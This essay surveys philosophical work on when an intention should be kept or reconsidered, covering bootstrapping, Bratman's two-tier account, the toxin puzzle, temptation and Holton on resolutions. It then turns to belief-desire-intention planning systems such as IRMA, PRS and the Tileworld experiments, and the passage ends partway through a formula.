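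Suppose you have no reason for or against doing something, and you happen to decide to do it. If intentions are reasons, you now have a reason to do it and none against, so you ought to do it, even though it was entirely optional before you decided. Philosophers call this bootstrapping and have argued about it at length. Broome found the idea that intentions create reasons incredible. "How could you create a reason for yourself out of nothing?" he asked, in a passage that Verbeek quotes in *On the Normativity of Intentions*. Verbeek is in the minority who think that people often do create reasons by intending.

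Titelbaum's discussion of the highway example supports Broome. As the driver nears the junction, he may have good reason not to reconsider which of the two roads to take. But if he does reconsider, it would be strange for him to count his earlier choice as an advantage of 280.

Cullity (2008) argues in *Decisions, Reasons and Rationality* that a decision can change a person's reasons without adding to them. He imagines choosing between a holiday in Melbourne and one in Tasmania when neither is better. At first he has sufficient reason to go to either place and decisive reason not to go to both. Once he decides on Tasmania, he no longer has sufficient reason to go to Melbourne, because he is now going to Tasmania and the reason not to do both still holds. Tasmania is no more attractive than it was before he decided. But if a friend offers him some spare maps, he now has a reason to take the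 one of Tasmania and leave the one of Melbourne.

This is a good answer to the charge that a decision must either work magic or do nothing. But it holds only if we assume that he will carry out the decision unless he changes it. Once he seriously reopens the question, he can't assume that he is going to Tasmania, and Melbourne is presumably an option again. So Cullity can explain why someone with a settled plan should take one map and not the other, but the explanation gives that person no reason to keep the plan.

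Sometimes a decision does give a person new reasons, by changing their situation. Cullity is standing in a supermarket queue when he realises that his toothpaste costs five cents more than a better brand. His mistaken choice has given him a reason to keep the toothpaste, because he is now in the queue and swapping it isn't worth losing his place. Groups are a more interesting exception. If a group reaches a decision by a fair procedure, its members may have a reason to carry it out even if they chose badly, because fairness requires them to respect the outcome. Even then, Cullity says, the decision counts only because of the further consideration of fairness.

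### How an intention binds

Broome answered that an intention binds a person through a rational requirement rather than by giving her a reason. Rationality requires her to intend the means she believes necessary to her end, but she may have no reason to take them, since the end may not be worth pursuing. Broome (2007) later went further, saying he had found no satisfactory argument that the requirements of rationality give people reasons at all.

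Suppose Abraham decides to obey and sets out with Isaac. While he intends to reach the mountain, he must do what getting there requires, and he violates this requirement if he drifts back home while still intending to go. But Broome held that a person may repudiate an intention without having a reason to, so Abraham can change his mind at the foot of the mountain and turn round without violating the requirement. He has then put his son through the journey for nothing, when he could have stayed at home. Broome accepted that a decision between incommensurable options is fragile in this way. Bratman later argued that switching back and forth between such options, which he calls shuffling, detracts from a person's self-governance.

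Cullity raised a different objection, that Broome's account covers too little. The problem comes from the restriction that dealt with the neighbour's donkey. In the version Cullity discusses, the requirement applies only if a person believes that the means will not come about unless she intends it *now*. A woman might intend to become an opera singer and know that she will need lessons, but never get round to planning any. On any given day she can truthfully think that planning them tomorrow would be soon enough, so she can go on like this for years without violating Broome's requirement.

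Cullity therefore proposed a requirement that applies over a stretch of time. A person must intend what she believes is a suitable means to her end if:

1. she has intended the end throughout the period;
2. she has believed throughout the period that she will suitably achieve it only if she intends some means by a certain time; and
3. she believes, at the end of the period, that the time has come.

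A means is suitable if it will achieve the end without frustrating any of the person's other intended ends. The time need not be a date, and for the singer it might be "while I am still young enough to train". Cullity adds that the person's beliefs about time must follow an orderly course. Someone who intends to choose a place for her Christmas holiday by September, and comes to believe in April that September has arrived, is confused about the calendar but has done nothing wrong as a planner. A companion requirement applies to people who intend to take the means but never act on that intention. If a person believes that only one means is suitable, and that the time for it has come, she must at least believe that she is taking it or trying to.

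These requirements are close to Bratman's means-end coherence, and they apply even to a person who thinks his own decision was a bad one. In Cullity's example, a person believes he should spend Sunday preparing for a meeting, decides to go to a concert anyway, and is then too lazy to book a ticket before the concert sells out. In his own view, he had no sufficient reason to go, and so none to buy a ticket. Cullity still counts him as irrational both for deciding against his better judgment and for failing to carry out his decision. Heـstill intended to go when he failed to book, and he could have corrected both faults by giving up that intention and preparing for his meeting.

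## When to keep a plan and when to reconsider it, 1987 to 1999

A person can always make her plans fit together by dropping one, as the man with no concert ticket could have done, so the demands of consistency and coherence don't limit how often she changes her mind. Someone who changed her mind every hour could be consistent and coherent at each moment and still never get to the airport. Bratman's norm of stability addresses this problem, but it can't require people to keep every plan, because it would be foolish for a traveller to keep packing for her Sunday flight after hearing that the airline had collapsed.

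Bratman developed a theory of when to reconsider a plan in his 1987 book. He refined it in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* after the philosopher Edward McClennen argued that its implications went further than Bratman had noticed. Bratman's main claim is that it is often reasonable for a person to act on an earlier intention even if she would reasonably have dropped it had she stopped to reconsider.

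### New information

Suppose a woman decides in the morning to go to the theatre that evening rather than a piano concert. Her tastes don't change during the day, but her beliefs do. Bratman sorted changes of belief by how they bear on the earlier decision.

If she hears that the theatre has burned down, she has to reconsider, because her plans must be consistent with her beliefs. No theory of stability is needed to explain this case. If she hears instead that an actor she loves has joined the cast, or that the pianist has cancelled, she normally has no reason to reconsider, since the news only strengthens the case for what she has already decided.

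The hard cases lie between these. She gets to the theatre and finds that tickets cost more than she expected, though she has enough money with her. Or she learns that the piano concert is cheaper than she thought, or that a string quartet she hadn't known about is playing nearby. She can still go to the theatre, but each discovery weakens the case for going or strengthens the case for something else. Bratman calls such a discovery a prima facie trigger of reconsideration.

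If her morning decision was only an interim report, as Davidson's comparison suggests, it now counts for nothing. Bratman first replies that reconsidering the question would take her time and effort.

### The cost of thinking again

Reconsidering takes time, and the woman can't do much else meanwhile. She has also built other plans around the theatre. By evening she has booked a table next door, promised a neighbour a lift home after the play and told her sister not to ring before eleven. To compare the quartet with the play properly, she would have to work out what to do about each of these. She might upset some of them even if she ended up seeing the play, because she could still be deciding when it started.

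Bratman therefore asks first whether she would change her mind if she reconsidered. In a *wouldn't-change* case, she would come to the same decision again. Her intention is stable here simply because her reasons for it are still good enough, an explanation Davidson could accept. In a *would-change* case, she would rationally choose something else. A would-change case is *worth-it* if she would gain more by switching than she would lose by reconsidering, and *not-worth-it* if she wouldn't.

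In a made-up example, a person meets something ten times in a year that seems at first to call for reconsidering her plan, and each reconsideration leaves her 10 units worse off.

| Kind of case | Number of cases | Gain from reconsidering, each | Cost, each | Total if she reconsiders them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would-change, worth-it | 2 | 30 | 10 | +40 |
| Would-change, not-worth-it | 3 | 5 | 10 | −15 |
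| Wouldn't-change | 5 | 0 | 10 | −50 |

If she always reconsiders, she ends the year with a net loss of 25 (40 − 15 − 50 = −25), whereas if she never reconsiders, she nets 0. She does best by reconsidering only in the two large cases, which nets her 40. In three other cases, she would reject her plan if she reconsidered it, but she does better by carrying it out without reconsidering.

### Habits of reconsideration

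The best policy is hard to follow because she usually can't tell which cases are the large ones without thinking them through, and doing that loses her 10. She could deliberate about *whether* to reconsider, but if she did this regularly she would be, in Bratman's words, "hopelessly tangled up". People mostly do neither, and instead notice some changes and let others go by without deciding to. Bratman calls the mechanisms behind this *habits of reconsideration*.

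Some habits of reconsidering are better than others. If all ten triggers looked alike to the person in the example, the average gain from reconsidering would be (2 × 30 + 3 × 5) ÷ 10 = 7.5, which is less than the 10 she loses each time she reconsiders, so she would do best to ignore them all. More plausibly, she has a rough sense of which changes are serious. Suppose she reconsiders in both large cases, one small one and one useless one. She gains 65 and loses 40, for a net of 25, which is less than the 40 she would net by reconsidering only in the large cases but more than the 0 she would get by ignoring every trigger.

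Bratman thought a habit could be reasonable without being perfect. Its expected long-run effect on the satisfaction of a person's rational desires only had to exceed an appropriate threshold, though he didn't say where that threshold lies.

In his two-tier pragmatic account, Bratman first judges habits by their long-run results, then judges a particular failure to reconsider by whether it came from a reasonable habit. He concludes that if it was reasonable for the woman to form her intention, and reasonable not to reconsider it since, then it is reasonable for her to still have it, and so to act on it. She can therefore reasonably buy the more expensive theatre ticket without reconsidering, even if she would have had a better evening at the quartet and would have realised this had she stopped to think.

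The results that matter include effects on other people. Bratman gives the example of planning to meet someone for lunch. If one person knows that the other doesn't readily reconsider her plans, he will be more willing to make the appointment and to go out of his way to keep it. A person's own later conduct matters in the same way. Someone starting to write a book has more reason to put up with the hard early months if she knows she won't reconsider the project every time she has a bad week.

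Considerations like these can favour a habit that is worse at identifying when reconsidering is worthwhile. Suppose the person in the example had a stiffer habit and reconsidered in just one of the large cases and none of the others. Her net gain would be 20 instead of 25. But if her friends trusted her more and their cooperation was worth a further 15 to her, the stiffer habit would leave her better off, with 35 instead of 25.

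### Smart's problem

Moral philosophers had already found a difficulty with theories that have this structure. A rule utilitarian holds that people should judge rules by their consequences and particular acts by whether they fit the best rules. J. J. C. Smart asked what she should do when she can see that breaking a good rule would have better consequences. For example, she may have made a promise to a dying person on a desert island and be able to do more good by breaking it. She accepts the rule about promises only because of the good it does, so it's hard to see how she can reasonably follow it here. Smart called following the rule in such a case "superstitious rule-worship".

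The objection applies most clearly to someone who asks for a justification both of her rules and of her individual acts. Bratman calls such people reflective agents, and his theory is about them, so the objection also applies to his account of habits. Suppose the theatregoer learns at the door that her daughter is playing in the quartet, for one night only, as a last-minute substitute. It's obvious to her that she would do better to reconsider, whatever time and effort that takes. If her generally excellent habits would lead her into the theatre anyway, following them would be worshipping a habit.

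One answer is that any sensible habit includes an exception for obvious cases. Bratman assumed something close to this in 1987. By 1992 he thought this was normally true but that he couldn't rely on it. On a pragmatic theory, whether a habit should have such an exception depends on the results, and in some situations people might do better without one.

He therefore restricted the theory. If a person finds it obvious that hers is a worth-it case, and she has no special reason to distrust her judgment, she must reconsider, just as she would have to if the theatre had burned down. She needn't know yet what she will do instead. Her habits of reconsideration don't apply to the case, so the theory can't require her to follow them.

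This restriction is convincing as far as the effort of thinking is concerned. People need the habits because they can't easily tell which cases are worth reconsidering, and in an obvious case they don't need them. It is less clear that the restriction suits the benefits of coordination. A friend waiting in a restaurant would like to know that the other person will come even if something obviously better turns up, so a firmer habit might serve them both.

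### Six views of stability

Bratman placed his account among six differing views of what makes an intention stable. In all six, intentions for the future are real states of mind.

1. On the interim-report view, an intention is only as stable as the reasons behind it.
2. A second view adds the costs of reconsidering. It can be reasonable to keep a plan that one would have dropped on reflection, but only because the reflection would have cost too much.
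3. A third view adds habits. It judges them by how well they pick out the worth-it cases and includes the restriction for obvious ones.
4. Bratman's own view also counts the effects of habits on coordination, between people and over one person's life.
5. The unrestricted two-tier view removes the restriction. If a habit of not reconsidering has good enough results over some range of cases, it is reasonable to follow it throughout that range, even when one can plainly see that one would now do better to stop.
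6. On the last view, stability comes from what intentions are in themselves and not from the results of having them. Bratman suggested that this may be the view of Michael Robins, who described intentions as normative commitments.

The first five views treat plans as progressively more binding on the people who make them. Bratman suspected that the sixth leads to bootstrapping, and he focused mostly on choosing between the fourth and the fifth.

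### The toxin puzzle

The case that divides them comes from Gregory Kavka's 1983 paper "The Toxin Puzzle". Somers (2010) reproduces Kavka's wording in *Kavka's toxin puzzle*. An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her a million dollars tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. She doesn't have to drink it to get the money, which would be in her account hours before she was due to drink.

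She would happily drink the toxin for a million dollars, but by tomorrow afternoon she will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. She will have good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. She knows all this tonight, so it's hard to see how she could intend to drink, rather than just tell herself that she does. Unlike the theatregoer, she won't learn anything unexpected.

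In McClennen's slightly modified version of the case, a machine also tests at midnight whether she has the capacity to carry out the plan, which she has only if she won't later reconsider and abandon it. She therefore can't win by intending at midnight to drink and then changing her mind at breakfast.

McClennen argued that a rational person can win the money by being what he called a resolute chooser. She makes the plan and sticks to it, provided that her earlier and later selves can both expect to benefit from a policy of doing so. She ends up rich and ill for a day, while someone who isn't resolute stays well but doesn't get the money. McClennen also thought that Bratman's premises led to this conclusion. Bratman had said that habits of not reconsidering are valuable partly because they help people coordinate with each other and with their own later selves. The woman offered the toxin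 has this kind of coordination problem, because tonight she benefits if she is going to drink it tomorrow, but tomorrow she won't benefit from drinking it. A habit of sticking to such plans would solve the problem.

David Gauthier, another defender of resolute choice, held that it is rational to keep a commitment as long as one's life will go better than it would have gone with no commitment at all (quoted in Mintoff 2002, *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*). The woman who drinks passes this test, because being rich and ill is better than having turned the offer down. On Bratman's view, she should compare only the futures still open to her in the afternoon. If the money is in her account, those futures are being rich and ill or being rich and well.

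Bratman agreed with McClennen that coordination has benefits beyond the thinking it saves, so he held the fourth view rather than the third. But McClennen's conclusion requires the fifth. In the afternoon, the woman will clearly see that she would do better to drop the plan, so she will be obliged to reconsider and will decide not to drink. An accurate machine will detect this at midnight, and she won't get the money. Bratman accepted that result for reflective people, but he allowed that a designer of an artificial agent might reasonably build in the unrestricted version.

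A defender of McClennen can object that it is strange for a pragmatist to stop here. The woman loses a million dollars because she is disposed to reopen the question, and Bratman himself judges such dispositions by their results. Bratman answers that the fifth view would have the same person believe both that her habits are justified by their results and that she should ignore an overwhelming argument from results when it's in front of her. He's right that these beliefs are uncomfortable to hold together. The resolute chooser would reply that she hasn't ignored the argument, since she considered it last night and saw that she would be poorer if she were the sort of person it persuaded.

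Cases with lower stakes make resolute choice look more natural. Mintoff takes one from Howard Sobel, who imagines offering someone a nickel if she now intends to hand him a red pencil in five minutes. He will pay her at once, and she keeps the nickel whether or not she hands over the pencil. It seems perfectly possible for a rational person to form this intention, take the nickel and hand over the pencil. Bratman's theory can arguably accommodate this. In the toxin case, a minute's reconsideration would save a day of pain, but passing someone a pencil is hardly more trouble than thinking about whether to do it, so she has little to gain from reconsidering and can expect that she won't.

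### Temptation and the no-regret condition

So far it looks as if people should follow their current preferences once they have reopened a question, but in some cases this seems to be bad advice. *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (Bratman 1999, first published in 1998) compares these cases with the toxin puzzle.

His example is a woman, Ann, who likes good beer with dinner and a good book afterwards, but can't concentrate on the book if she has more than one beer. Before dinner, she prefers one beer and the book to more beer and no book. Every evening, once she has finished the first beer, she prefers a second beer to the book, and after dinner her original preference returns. She knows all this in advance. Like the woman with the toxin, Ann plans to do something, nothing unexpected happens, and when the time comes she would rather do something else. Yet it seems right for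 Ann to keep to one beer and wrong for the other woman to drink the toxin.

Bratman compared two existing approaches, sophistication and resolution, and Alberts sets out the principles behind them in *Bratman on Intending*. The *standard view* is that what it is rational for a person to do, given her ends, depends on how she ranks her options when she acts. The *linking principle* is roughly that a person shouldn't decide now to do something later if she supposes that she will do otherwise when the time comes and everything is as she expected. *Sophistication* accepts both principles. A sophisticated planner makes only plans she will still favour when she has to act on them. *Resolution*, McClennen's approach, keeps the linking principle but gives up the standard view, so that a person should carry out a plan if it was the best one to make and nothing unforeseen has happened.

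Neither sophistication nor resolution gives the right answer in both cases. Sophistication handles the toxin case correctly, but it implies that Ann can't even plan to have just one beer, because she knows she will want a second. Resolution lets Ann keep to her plan but also requires the other woman to drink the toxin. Bratman objected that resolution fails to take seriously that people are "temporally and causally located". By the afternoon, the morning's payment is in the past and the woman can no longer affect it.

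His alternative, the no-regret condition, concerns how a person will regard her choice later. Ann will be glad if she sticks with her plan and will regret it if she doesn't. So, other things equal, she should stick with it, even though she now prefers the second beer. The woman in the toxin case, by contrast, would regret drinking the toxin, because the money was already hers. She should therefore act on her preference at the time, which is not to drink. Since she can foresee this at midnight, she can't rationally form the intention to drink.

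| Approach | The toxin | The second beer |
|---|---|---|
| Sophistication | She can't plan to drink it | Ann can't plan on just one |
| Resolution | She plans to drink it and does | Ann plans on one and stops there |
| No-regret condition | She can't plan to drink it | Ann plans on one and stops there |

This goes beyond the two-tier account, as Bratman later made clear. That account covers people who don't reconsider, but Ann may well look at the second bottle and ask herself whether to have it. In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower* (2005), Bratman thought the usefulness of stable plans still supports some presumption in favour of the earlier plan at that point, but only as a burden of proof. A clear present preference for something else normally overrides it, and insisting on the plan regardless would be "policy worship", by analogy with Smart's "rule worship". For the plan to prevail,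 something else has to weaken the authority of the present preference, and he thought expected regret could do this.

Ann might ask why she should care at dinner how she will feel at ten o'clock. Bratman's answer is that someone who makes plans projects herself into the future and normally identifies with how she will see things then, rather than looking at her future attitudes as an outsider would. On this view, her expected regret is more than an unpleasant feeling that a good enough beer might outweigh. This seems true of Ann, who planned the evening around the book. It is less obvious that identifying with her ten o'clock view gives it more authority than the view she has at dinner, which is also hers. Bratman claimed only that expected regret can *sometimes* have this effect.

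### Which later attitudes count

The condition also depends on choosing the right later time. Ann may be pleased with the second beer for twenty minutes and regret it only when she opens her book. Bratman called the relevant time "plan's end". Hinchman (2017), in *Narrative and the Stability of Intention*, explains this as the point after which the person won't change her attitude to what she did.

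Hinchman raises a problem for this definition. Suppose a woman is about to join a cult that she knows will make her hate her parents for the rest of her life. She plans to spend a week with them first to show them how much she loves them now, though she expects to regret that week permanently. If plan's end is when her attitude stops changing, she will regret the visit at plan's end, so the no-regret condition should count against it. But her future hatred doesn't make it irrational to plan the visit or go through with it. The example is far-fetched, but it shows that an attitude doesn't deserve authority just because it comes last and stays. The person must also be able to judge fairly, later, what she was trying to do.

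Hinchman also distinguishes regret from disappointment. Any plan may turn out badly through bad luck, and people form intentions knowing this. Conversely, the woman who drinks the toxin needn't be disappointed, since a million dollars is worth a day's illness. But she will regret having followed her intention and feel, in Hinchman's words, "like an idiot", because she could have had the money without the illness. Hinchman concludes that the condition should concern whether a person will regret having let her earlier intention guide her. This is an improvement, because it explains why the money doesn't console her.

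In his later work on governing oneself over time, Bratman tied "plan's end" more closely to the content of the plan. Ann's plan to resist temptation covers both the moment when the waiter comes round and the time afterwards when she will look back on how she did. This helps with the cult example, since the woman's plan for the visit presumably doesn't extend to what she will think of it years later as a member.

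### Holton on resolutions

Richard Holton agreed with much of this but thought that people resist temptation more simply, by not reconsidering their resolutions. *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton 2003) starts from an account of weakness of will he published in 1999. Philosophers usually identify weakness of will with akrasia, which is acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Holton imagines a man who is convinced that he should give up meat but has never intended to. He is akratic, but it would be odd to call him weak-willed. A man who keeps vowing to give up meat and keeps ordering steak is weak-willed, because he fails to stick to his resolutions.

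Holton treats a resolution as a special kind of intention, meant partly to defeat contrary inclinations that the person expects to have. Someone who drops a plan to eat at one restaurant because she now fancies another may be fickle. If she resolved to work this evening because she knew she would be tempted not to, and then gives in, she is weak-willed. But revising a resolution is sometimes reasonable. If someone resolves to go two days without water just to see what it's like, and is desperately thirsty after one day, she would be stubborn to carry on. Holton therefore defines weakness of will as *unreasonably* revising a resolution in response to the desires it was supposed to defeat.

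A resolution seems to raise the bootstrapping problem again. Holton's example is a young, healthy smoker who has good reason to give up soon but no particular reason to give up today. It's reasonable for her to enjoy this morning's cigarette if she has resolved to stop next week, but to refuse it if she has resolved to stop today. Her resolution to stop today appears to have created a reason to refuse a cigarette that she could otherwise reasonably have smoked.

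Holton replies by distinguishing *revising* a resolution from *reconsidering* it. The smoker's resolution isn't an extra consideration to weigh against the pleasure of the cigarette. If she weighed the question afresh, she might well decide to smoke. But she has to reopen the question before she can change her answer, and it can be reasonable not to reopen it, because people who hold firm are better at achieving their long-term goals. This is a two-tier account like Bratman's, applied to the cases that Bratman thought needed something more.

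Holton supported his claim that willpower is a distinct faculty with psychological experiments. In one, people who had made themselves eat radishes while chocolates were on offer gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles. In another, people who had suppressed their emotions during a film let go of a handgrip exerciser sooner. He took such results to show that willpower tires like a muscle. Large replication studies have since found little or no such effect. But his account of resolutions doesn't depend on it, and he noted that the experiments gave no evidence that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

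Temptation often changes what people think as well as what they want. The smoker may come to believe that one more cigarette would be for the best, and then by keeping her resolution she seems to act against her own judgment. Holton answers, in the abstract of "Rational Resolve" (2004) given in his *Bibliography*, that it can be rational to leave closed both the question of what to do and that of what it would be best to do. A resolute person therefore never forms the new judgment, though she would if she thought about the matter. Holton developed the account at length in *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* (2009), where a resolution includes a second-order intention not to let temptation deflect the original intention. Liberman objects in *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) that this second intention is as exposed to temptation as the first.

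Holton and Bratman also differ slightly over the toxin. According to Hinchman, they agree that nobody could rationally intend to drink it in an isolated case. But Holton imagines a perverse god who gives the necessities of life to people who intend to endure pointless suffering later. In that world, parents would do well to raise their children not to reconsider such intentions, and a person raised this way could rationally expect to follow through and so could form the intention. Hinchman replies that making such cases common doesn't help, because the person will still see each time that she could have reconsidered, kept what she had been given and avoided the suffering.

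Bratman disagreed with Holton mainly about people who do reconsider. He accepted that refusing to reopen a question is often a good way to resist temptation, but thought that many people reopen it and still resist. Ann can think about the second beer, admit that she would now prefer it to the book, and order coffee. Holton's account can explain why it would have been reasonable for her not to think about the beer, but not why she can still rationally refuse it once she has. Bratman tried to show that her refusal can be rational by appealing to how she will feel at ten o'clock.

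## Planning machines built on the theory, from 1987

Someone who builds a machine that makes plans has to decide when it will reconsider them, and program it to do so. People also have habits of reconsideration, but nobody designs these, and a person may never notice having them. By 1988 Bratman was working on the design problem with David Israel and Martha Pollack, researchers at SRI International, a research institute near Stanford.

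Most earlier planning programs worked out a complete sequence of actions before doing anything, and their designers assumed that the world would stay the same in the meantime. Decision theory could compare courses of action, but someone had to supply them. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) described a design for a machine that would both find options and compare them, in a world that might change while it was still thinking. They argued that the machine could manage this if its existing plans limited how much it had to think about.

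### The IRMA design

Researchers soon called the design IRMA, for Intelligent Resource-bounded Machine Architecture. It has separate stores for the agent's beliefs, desires and adopted plans. A fourth store, the plan library, contains recipes for action that the agent knows but may never use, such as a scheme for robbing a bank.

An option passes through the design in these steps:

1. The *means-end reasoner* takes a partial plan and proposes ways to fill it in. If the agent intends to read a certain book today, it might propose going to the library or to a bookshop. It can run at any time, but it has to run when a plan is about to become means-end incoherent.
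2. The *opportunity analyser* proposes options that aren't means to anything the agent already intends. It responds to changes in the world, including threats that the agent could avoid.
3. The *compatibility filter* checks each proposed option against the agent's plans and passes on the ones that fit.
4. The *filter override mechanism* runs alongside the filter. It contains a set of conditions, and if an option that doesn't fit meets one of them, the agent considers it anyway and reopens the plan that stood in its way.
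5. *Deliberation* weighs the remaining options against one another and produces an intention, which joins the agent's plans.

The filter saves effort only if it is much quicker than deliberation. Bratman and his co-authors suggested that it might just check whether two activities overlap in time and place, which a computer can do quickly even for many plans. They accepted that a quick filter could be "leaky" and let through options that conflict with the agent's plans, or "clogged" and block options that don't.

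Whether the filter excludes an option also depends on how much the agent has settled. Someone who plans to spend all her cash on lunch can't also plan to buy a book with cash, but she can plan to buy a book and leave open how to pay, because she could use a credit card.

### A robot with a spare tube

Bratman and colleagues illustrated the design with Rosie, an imaginary robot that repairs computer equipment. Its first job is to fix a faulty screen. Picture tubes often burn out, so the robot plans to replace the tube and takes a new one along.

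When the robot arrives, it finds that someone has turned the contrast right down. The opportunity analyser proposes turning it up. This option fails the compatibility filter, because the robot already intends to fix the screen by replacing the tube. But suppose tubes are expensive, so the designer has included an override for any proposal that might save one. The option then goes to deliberation, where the robot compares turning a knob with fitting a new tube, drops its original intention and turns up the contrast.

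In another version, the screen does need a tube, and the robot finds a spare of a slightly different kind already there. Using the spare is incompatible with using the tube it brought, so this option fails the filter too. If one tube is usually about as good as another, the designer has no reason to include an override for such cases, and the robot fits the tube it brought without comparing the two.

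Bratman and his co-authors called the robot *cautious* when it reconsiders its plan and *bold* when it doesn't. They described six cases.

| What the robot finds | What it does | Does this pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned down | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes |
| The old tube can be repaired, which is slightly better than replacing it | Reconsiders and repairs it, but loses more time than the repair was worth | No |
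| The old tube can be repaired but would soon fail again | Reconsiders, then replaces it as planned | No |
| A spare tube, worse than its own | Carries on | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better, and the comparison would have been easy | Carries on | No |
| A spare tube, slightly better, but the comparison would have got in the way of important work | Carries on | Yes |

In the last case the robot fits the worse tube, though it would have chosen the better one if it had stopped to think. Bratman and his co-authors held that this does not count against the design, because thinking would have taken more effort than the better tube was worth. Bratman's later distinction between worth-it and not-worth-it cases came from this classification.

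No designer can write an override that gets every case right. If she makes it less sensitive, the robot will waste less time on repairable tubes but miss more worthwhile changes. A perfect override would also make deliberation unnecessary, because a robot that reconsidered only when this would lead to a worthwhile change might as well adopt the new option without deliberating.

### The Procedural Reasoning System and its successors

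IRMA was a design on paper, but Michael Georgeff and Amy Lansky had already described a working program with a similar structure, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), in 1986. Georgeff and Ingrand (1989), in *Decision-Making in an Embedded Reasoning System*, applied PRS to faults in the jets that control which way the space shuttle points. Astronauts handled these faults by following prepared procedures, which were partial plans for use in a changing situation.

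PRS has a database of beliefs, a set of goals, and a library of procedures. Each procedure has a triggering condition, such as a new goal or an alarm, and a body that lists subgoals to achieve. On each cycle, the program compares its new beliefs and goals with the triggering conditions, selects one or more procedures that apply, and adds them to its intentions. It then works on one step of one intention. If the step is a simple action, PRS performs it, and if it is a subgoal, PRS looks for a procedure to achieve it. The program can therefore start on a plan while most of the details are still open.

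Comparing beliefs with triggering conditions involves no open-ended reasoning, so Georgeff and Ingrand could calculate how long an event might go unnoticed. Suppose each action takes at most *p* seconds, at most *n* events happen each second, and PRS needs *t* seconds to find the procedures for each event. At most *nR* events happen during a delay of *R* seconds, and they take up to *nRt* seconds to process. So the longest delay is R = p + nRt, which gives R = p ÷ (1 − nt). With made-up values of 0.2 seconds for *p*, 0.05 seconds for *t* and 8 events a second, *R* is 0.2 ÷ 0.6, or a third of a second. At 20 events a second, *nt* reaches 1 and the program is no longer guaranteed to keep up.

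PRS is committed to its chosen means as well as to its ends. If it has decided to achieve a goal through three subgoals, it pursues them without considering alternatives, even if a better one has since appeared. It also fits new tasks around old ones. If a request for a pressure reading arrives while PRS is checking whether a pressure sensor is faulty, it postpones the request until it finishes the check.

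Procedures about the program's own beliefs, goals and intentions can change any of this behaviour. Georgeff and Ingrand compared them to IRMA's override. The system is cautious if the programmer lets these procedures run often, and bold if they rarely run. In tests with a simulator, several copies of PRS working together detected and recovered from most of the possible faults in the jets, including leaks and failed sensors.

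Computer scientists call designs of this kind belief-desire-intention systems, or BDI systems. In *BDI Agents* (1995), Rao and Georgeff explained that standard decision theory requires an agent to choose afresh whenever its situation changes, while an ordinary computer program runs to the end regardless. A BDI system can do something in between because it records the course of action it has chosen.

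OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data, had one software agent for each arriving aircraft and others for jobs such as modelling the wind, up to seventy or eighty in all. One agent worked out the best order for the aircraft to land in. It kept to that order until it believed that they had all landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. If the wind shifted but the aircraft could still meet their landing times, the agent did not work out a new order, although another order might by then have been slightly better.

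Rao and Georgeff considered the 1988 design too abstract for practical use. Their own programs simplified the theory a good deal, for example by storing only simple beliefs about the present state of the world. Using plans could make a program much easier to change. When plans replaced the FORTRAN rules in an air combat simulator, changing the simulated pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months.

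### Persistent goals and three kinds of commitment

PRS normally gives up on a goal after trying each applicable procedure once. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque wanted to say more generally when an agent may give up. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), based their account on the idea of a persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if:

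1. it has the goal that this will be true at some time, and believes that it isn't true yet; and
2. it won't drop the goal until it believes either that the thing has come true or that it never will.

Cohen and Levesque first defined intending an action as having a persistent goal of doing it and of believing, just beforehand, that one is about to do it. The belief requirement excludes doing it by accident. They also allowed for weaker commitments, which an agent may drop for some other specified reason, such as no longer needing to make the trip.

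Georgeff and Ingrand had objected to an earlier version of this theory, arguing that a machine rarely has enough information to prove a goal impossible. A machine that could give up only after succeeding or finding such a proof might keep trying for a very long time. They thought it more practical to give up when every available method had failed.

Whereas Cohen and Levesque had defined intention in terms of beliefs and goals over time, Rao and Georgeff followed Bratman in treating it as a separate state in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991). This let Rao and Georgeff describe several kinds of agent that differ in when they give up an intention.

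A *blindly committed* agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. In their logic, the rule is:

INTEND(inevitable ◇p) → inevitable [INTEND(inevitable ◇p) U BEL(p)]

Here ◇ means "eventually" and U means "until". If the agent intends that *p* will come true whatever happens, it will keep this intention, whatever happens, until it believes *p*. A *single-minded* agent keeps the intention until it believes *p* or no longer believes that *p* is possible. An *open-minded* agent keeps it until it believes *p* or no longer has *p* as a goal.

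Suppose the Sunday traveller hears that her airline has collapsed. If she is single-minded, she drops her intention to fly. If she is blindly committed, she can't drop it, and since the logic requires agents to believe that what they intend is possible, she has to reject the news. If the airline is fine but she no longer wants to go home, an open-minded traveller gives up the flight and a single-minded one still takes it. An agent can also mix these strategies, for instance by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means to them.

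The logic implies that a blindly committed agent will always come to believe that it has succeeded. This follows almost directly from two assumptions, that the agent eventually gives up every intention and that it gives one up only when it believes it has succeeded. Rao and Georgeff pointed out that the result doesn't even depend on whether the agent acts on its intentions. They also proved the more useful result that a single-minded agent will come to believe it has succeeded if it does only what it intends to do and keeps its beliefs about where its actions will lead. If its beliefs are also true, it will actually succeed.

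The logic also distinguishes what an agent intends from what it merely expects. Someone may intend to have a tooth filled and believe that this always hurts without intending the pain, just as Bratman's marathon runner doesn't intend to wear down her sneakers.

### Testing commitment in the Tileworld

The logic describes different kinds of commitment but doesn't show which works best. To study this experimentally, Pollack and Marc Ringuette built a simulated world called the Tileworld, which they described in 1990. An agent moves around a grid with obstacles and scores points by pushing tiles into holes. Holes appear and disappear as it works, so it has to decide whether to keep working on the hole it has chosen or consider another.

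Bratman and his co-authors hadn't specified the conditions in IRMA's override, so Pollack and Ringuette had to supply one. Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out their method. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its present one by over some fixed number of points. When it deliberates, it can use a more careful measure:

value of a hole = points ÷ (distance to the hole + twice the distance from the hole to each tile it needs)

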